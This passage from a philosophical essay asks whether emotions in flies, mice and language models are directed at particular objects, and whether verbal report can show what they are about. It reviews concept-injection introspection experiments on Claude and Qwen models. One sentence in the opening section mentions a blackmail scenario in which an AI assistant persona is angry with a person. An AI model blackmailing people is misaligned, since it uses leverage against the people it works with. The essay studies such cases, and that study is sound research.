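### Being angry and writing an angry character

Even a clear result would leave open whether the network has the emotion or only represents a character who has it, a doubt that does not arise for mice. A novelist can write a character who is furious with one particular neighbour, and keep every detail of that anger consistent, without being angry with anybody. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the assistant as something like a character that the network is writing, and the directions they found apply equally well to the user or to a person in a story. When "angry" is active in the blackmail scenario, the network may be representing that Alex is angry with Kyle without itself being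 angry with him.

The researchers answer that it would be a mistake to dismiss the directions as mere character simulation, because the model does its work by playing the assistant, so what the character feels affects what the model does. They are right that this matters in practice, but causing behaviour is not enough to make a represented emotion the network's own. An actor playing an angry man may break a real vase while feeling perfectly calm.

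One could test whether a character's anger has effects outside the role. The network might write a tirade by a character who hates a certain landlord, and then, as the assistant, advise a different user about that landlord and about another with the same record. If the advice were no harsher than after a calm scene, the anger would have been confined to the character. The findings so far are mixed. Claude has separate directions for the present speaker's emotions and the other speaker's, which suggests that it could keep them apart, but in Xing and colleagues' experiment, the emotion added to the photograph spread to answers about the assistant.

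Some critics set a higher standard. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that Claude's representations alter its output but do not reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation, as emotions do in animals. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) accepts that language models have a limited functional organisation of emotion, but argues that an emotional character would also need something like a body to regulate, continuity over time and an integrated model of itself. Adolphs and Andler, who think a robot could have emotions, would presumably require less.

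Persistence is the emotion primitive that Claude most clearly seems to lack, though Sofroniew and colleagues doubt that it is fair to require it of a network that can look back at everything it has read. In the mouse, aggression continued after the opponent was gone but seemed to carry little information about which opponent it was. If Claude instead retrieves anger from the tokens that describe an offence when the offender is mentioned again, the anger does not stay active between mentions, but it is tied to a particular person when it returns.

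## Can only verbal report show what an emotion is about?

A language model, unlike a fly or a mouse, can answer when someone asks whom it is angry with. Psychologists usually treat answers to such questions as the best evidence of what people feel. If only verbal report can show what an emotion is about, researchers cannot discover what any emotion a fly or mouse has is about, and language models should be the easiest case.

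### A shadow, a predator or danger

Suppose the experiment with the two expanding discs works, and an agitated fly keeps further from the disc that has just expanded. That would be good evidence that the fly is afraid of that disc, but it would leave open what the fly takes the disc to be. It might fear a growing dark patch, a predator or just something dangerous. In the wild these usually occur together, so a fly that feared any one of them would behave in much the same way. Philosophers call this problem the *indeterminacy of content*. The same problem arises with the frog that snaps at both flies and pellets.

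The roundworm *C. elegans* crawls towards diacetyl, an odour that usually comes from food, and crosses a harmful barrier of copper or fructose more readily when the odour is stronger. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, find no sign that the worm distinguishes the odour from the food. The response presumably evolved because it leads the worm to food, but nothing the worm does shows that it is seeking food and not just the smell.

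Human emotions can be much more specific. Lex Luthor fears Superman but not Clark Kent, because he doesn't know that they are the same man. A full account of what Luthor fears therefore has to include how he thinks of the man as well as which man it is. No fly experiment shows anything like this. A fly might run from the shadow of a moving paddle and later walk across the paddle at rest, but a toy car with a light sensor could behave the same way.

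Luthor could simply tell us that he fears Superman but not Clark Kent, which is the best argument for relying on reports. But his behaviour also shows how he thinks of the man, since he runs from him in the cape and ignores him in glasses. Behaviour is less useful when two descriptions apply in all the same situations. For example, Luthor would hide from Superman at the same moments whether he feared being sent to prison or being humiliated. Asking him would be the easiest way to find out which he feared.

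### LeDoux's restriction

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, whose laboratory did much of the research on freezing in rats, has a different reason for giving verbal reports special weight. According to *Towards a comparative science of emotion* (Paul, Sher and colleagues, 2020), he thinks the words "emotion" and "fear" imply conscious experience like ours, and prefers to speak of "survival circuits" in animals. Since verbal report is the accepted way to check for conscious feelings, his proposal in practice reserves emotion words for creatures that can report their states.

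The choice of words has practical consequences. In *A Science of Emotion without Feelings*, Adolphs says that LeDoux and Danny Pine used the distinction to argue that animal tests of anti-anxiety drugs are invalid. A drug might make a patient willing to enter situations she used to avoid, but she still says she feels as anxious as ever. Adolphs rejects their conclusion but agrees that such a drug would fail at one of its main purposes.

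Barrett's theory also makes emotions in animals doubtful, because it requires the subject to have emotion concepts. On her theory, there is no fear without a concept of fear (Birch 2024, *Emotionless Animals?*). But Barrett does not think these concepts depend on language. Birch suggests amending the theory so that emotion concepts work like concepts of smells, which many animals could plausibly have.

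Even if LeDoux is right about feelings, evidence other than verbal report could show what a state is about. Dannie could report her panic in the night, though it seemed to be about nothing. An unconscious state could also make an animal avoid one disc more than another. LeDoux would not call that state fear, but he would have no reason to deny that it was directed at the disc.

A better argument for reports is that researchers chose many of their other measures because they match what people say. Mendl, Neville and Paul (2022), in *Bridging the Gap*, give the example of the judgement-bias test, which grew out of findings about people who reported how they felt. They warn that inferring feelings from such measures becomes less plausible the more distantly a species is related to humans. This is a serious problem for deciding whether a bee feels bad, but a less serious one for finding an emotion's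 object, because researchers can measure whether a fly avoids one disc more than the other without relying on human reports.

### Doubts about reports

Adolphs and Andler object that relying on reports would exclude infants and people with aphasia. Suppose a woman is afraid of her neighbour's dog and then loses her speech after a stroke. If she still crosses the road to avoid that dog and no other, few people would doubt what she is afraid of. Adolphs and Andler add that reports are hard to compare even between people who can speak, because languages have different words for feelings.

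Anderson and Adolphs treat a verbal report as one more effect of the central state. In his essay, Adolphs describes emotions as latent variables, hidden causes that scientists infer from several kinds of evidence. He accepts reports as one such kind in humans. On this view, reports are valuable because they are detailed, but other evidence can outweigh them. If a man says he is angry with his landlord but is only ever rude to his wife, researchers need not believe him.

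People can also be wrong about their own emotions. Adolphs notes that they may be conscious of an emotion but not of what triggered it. Paul and colleagues add that some people are poor at recognising their emotions, that others lie, and that memory distorts reports about the past. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their behaviour and infer plausible ones afterwards. The misattribution experiments give some support to this view, despite their weaknesses.

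A defender of reports could reply that these mistakes concern causes. A woman may not realise that a bad night made her short-tempered, and still be right that she is angry with her brother. That is fair, but people can also be wrong about the object of an emotion. A man may say he is angry with his wife about the washing-up when what bothers him is her promotion. His friends might work this out by noticing that he complains about the dishes only when she talks about her new job.

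### Does history decide what a state is about?

If teleosemantics is right, what a fly's state is about depends on its evolutionary or learning history, which researchers can't observe in an arena. Adolphs and Andler hold a similar view about emotions. They imagine a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person that has just come into existence. It would behave exactly like the person and claim to have emotions, but they deny that it would have any, because it has no history to determine what its states are for.

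Scarantino objects that this conflicts with their own method. They recommend inferring an emotion's function from what it does now, as alien scientists watching life on earth would. But "function" can mean either a state's *causal role*, which is what it currently contributes to an organism's capacities, or its *etiological function*, which is the past benefit that explains why selection kept it. If function means causal role, the duplicate has emotions, because it can do everything the person can. Etiological function depends on history, so watching present behaviour cannot by itself reveal it. Scarantino recommends causal role, because it explains behaviour and is much easier to discover.

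Adolphs and Andler reply that they need both. Without history, they say, nobody could tell a malfunction from a proper function. A rat that fears a tone in a laboratory gains no survival advantage, but they still call its state fear because that state protected rats in their natural environment. They treat present behaviour as evidence about history, and they allow that the duplicate could soon acquire functional states by interacting with the world.

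Their reply is sensible advice about method, but the two kinds of function can still give different answers about what a state is about. Suppose a fly's agitation now follows moving shadows and nothing else, whether or not a predator casts them. The agitation's current causal role would be a reason to say it is about moving shadows. Its evolutionary history would be a reason to say it is about predators, since shadows themselves never harmed flies, and the fly's response to a paddle would then be a false alarm. An experimenter can test the first answer by presenting shadows and predators separately, but testing the second also requires knowing what threatened the fly's ancestors.

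Neither answer depends on words. If history determines what a state is about, verbal reports have the same limits as other behaviour, because the duplicate would say "I'm afraid of that bear" as fluently as the original.

### When biologists know the circuit

The neurogeneticist Björn Brembs raises a more general problem for behavioural evidence in commenting on Jonathan Birch's proposed criteria for sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. One criterion is the motivational trade-off, as when a worm balances hunger against the risk of drying out. Brembs argues that once biologists know the circuit, this trade-off turns out to be a single inhibitory synapse, which discredits the idea that the worm was weighing anything. His other example is a courting fly that ignores a shadow because dopamine has gradually suppressed its threat detectors. He warns that as such discoveries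 accumulate, scientists could define away every criterion based on classifying behaviour, even though the behaviour had not changed.

The same could happen to evidence that a state has an object. A fly might seem to fear one particular disc until someone finds the synapse that the disc's expansion strengthened.

Speech is also behaviour that depends on circuits. If finding the circuit behind a behaviour were enough to discredit it as evidence of emotion, a complete map of the human brain would discredit every human report of fear. Hardly anyone would accept that, so a behaviour's value as evidence must depend on the kind of circuit that produces it.

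On trade-offs, Brown and Birch similarly conclude that researchers should use knowledge of circuits to refine behavioural criteria and need not abandon them. In the worm, some trade-off decisions need only three neurons, two that sense chemicals and one that combines their signals, and nothing in the circuit seems to represent food. Bumblebees appear to do more. In an experiment by Gibbons and colleagues, bees chose between a hot feeder and a cooler one, which held sugar of different strengths. They tolerated the heat if the sugar there was much richer, and they chose where to land before they could feel the heat or taste the sugar, so they must have relied on memory or learned associations. Ten bees kept to the same pattern even when the feeders were empty.

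Knowing which circuits produced a particular report could discredit it in the same way. If an electrode made a patient say "I'm afraid of the dog" by stimulating the brain areas that control speech, nobody would take her words as evidence that she feared the dog. A report is good evidence only if the state it describes helped to produce it. Researchers can rarely check this in people, but they can in a language model.

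### Planting a thought in a language model

Fluent reports from language models are weak evidence because models learn from text in which people describe their own minds. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, says this teaches them how to act as if they could introspect, whether or not they can. A model that has read thousands of complaints about landlords could name a landlord as the target of its anger only because such sentences usually continue that way. People also learn emotion words from others, but they cry and turn away from things long before they can talk.

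Lindsey requires a model's report of its own state to be accurate and to depend on that state. The model must not have worked out the answer by reading its own earlier output, and it must register the state before putting it into words. He admits that his evidence for this last condition is indirect.

In experiments first released in October 2025, Lindsey told Claude models that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern for a word such as "dust" to their activity, and asked whether they noticed anything. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials, and it never reported one in 100 trials without an injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have relied on seeing the word in its own answer. Some answers also described emotional reactions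 to the injection, but Lindsey says his experiment cannot show whether these descriptions had any basis.

In another experiment, he inserted the word "bread" into the model's previous answer, where it made no sense. The model normally called the word an accident, but if he had also added the concept of bread to its earlier activity, it accepted the word as intentional. The report depended on an internal state, as it should, but was wrong about where the word had come from, as when people mistake the effect of bad weather for dissatisfaction with their lives.

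Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected an injection in up to 53.9% of its coherent answers, but it never named the right concept in more than 13.9%. About three quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, it detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less at many layers. They conclude that the model detects that something is unusual without identifying what it is, and they compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. At one setting, the model also claimed in 29% of its answers to feel as though it had hands, so even its reports of detecting something need controls.

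If emotions worked like this, a person's report of being upset could be reliable even if they were guessing what they were upset about.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Latent Introspection*. A smaller Qwen model almost always denied that a concept had been planted in it. When they first showed it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. Its answers about which of nine concepts they had planted carried 1.05 bits of information, up from 0.61. Perfect answers would have carried about 3.2 bits if the nine were equally common. Lederman and Mahowald object that planting a concept also makes a model more likely to mention it, whether or not the model recognises anything.

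Training can make reports more accurate without making them more trustworthy. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found that ordinary training led to "causal bypass", in which a report relies on something correlated with the state rather than the state itself. For example, a model might learn to report anger whenever a user is rude. They reduced the problem by changing the internal values during training and teaching the model to report the changed ones. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, injections made the model more inclined to answer "yes" to any question, which fully explained its apparent ability to detect them.

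*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tested whether a model would report emotions and pain when patterns for them were injected into it. With a pain pattern active, one of five configurations named pain in 1.9% of its reports, and the other four never did. Sadness and fear left some trace in the reports. But a model that had not received the injection could often recognise the emotion by reading the steered model's answers. In this case, what the steered model wrote about other things was better evidence of its state than its own report. Asking can also disturb the state. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that requests for a numerical rating displaced the state that researchers were trying to measure.

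None of these experiments planted an emotion directed at one thing among several. The test with the two contractors could fill this gap if researchers also asked the network which contractor it was angrier with. If the network named the contractor whose message it had read with the anger pattern intact, and this answer matched the fees it deducted, the report would be good evidence of whom its anger was about.

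### How specific can wordless evidence be?

Researchers can find out without verbal report which of two equally alarming things an animal's state is directed at. They can also find out whether the animal responds only to a sign or also to what the sign predicts. Rescorla's rats, for example, responded to both the cue and the shock they expected.

Researchers could even create something like Luthor's situation. In sensory preconditioning, rodents that learn to fear one stimulus also fear the stimulus it was paired with. Luthor would similarly start to fear Clark Kent if he learned that Kent was Superman, but he would also fear Kent if he thought Kent was a friend who might call Superman. To tell these possibilities apart in a mouse, researchers could teach it that a certain smell and a striped coat belong to the same rival, then let it smell the rival behind one door while the striped coat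 appeared at another. The mouse should be surprised if it took the smell and the coat to belong to one animal, but not if it took them to belong to two companions.

Some distinctions may make no difference to anything an animal does or could learn to do. If no experience could lead a fly to treat a predator differently from any other danger overhead, there may be no fact about which of the two it fears. "Something dangerous overhead" would then be the most precise correct description, and we could not give a more precise one even if the fly could speak.

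Language is most helpful for identifying what an emotion is about when the event is past and can't be repeated, or when the emotion could be about different facts of the same event. Suppose a woman leaves her father's funeral upset with her brother. She may be upset that he started without her or that he left her out of his speech. Her tears and her coldness towards him would look the same either way, but she can say which it is. Her answer may be partly a guess, but language can also help check it. If her anger fades when someone tells her that the priest insisted on starting, she was probably upset that her brother started without her. An experimenter can change an animal's view of a single fact in this way only if the animal can sense the change for itself.
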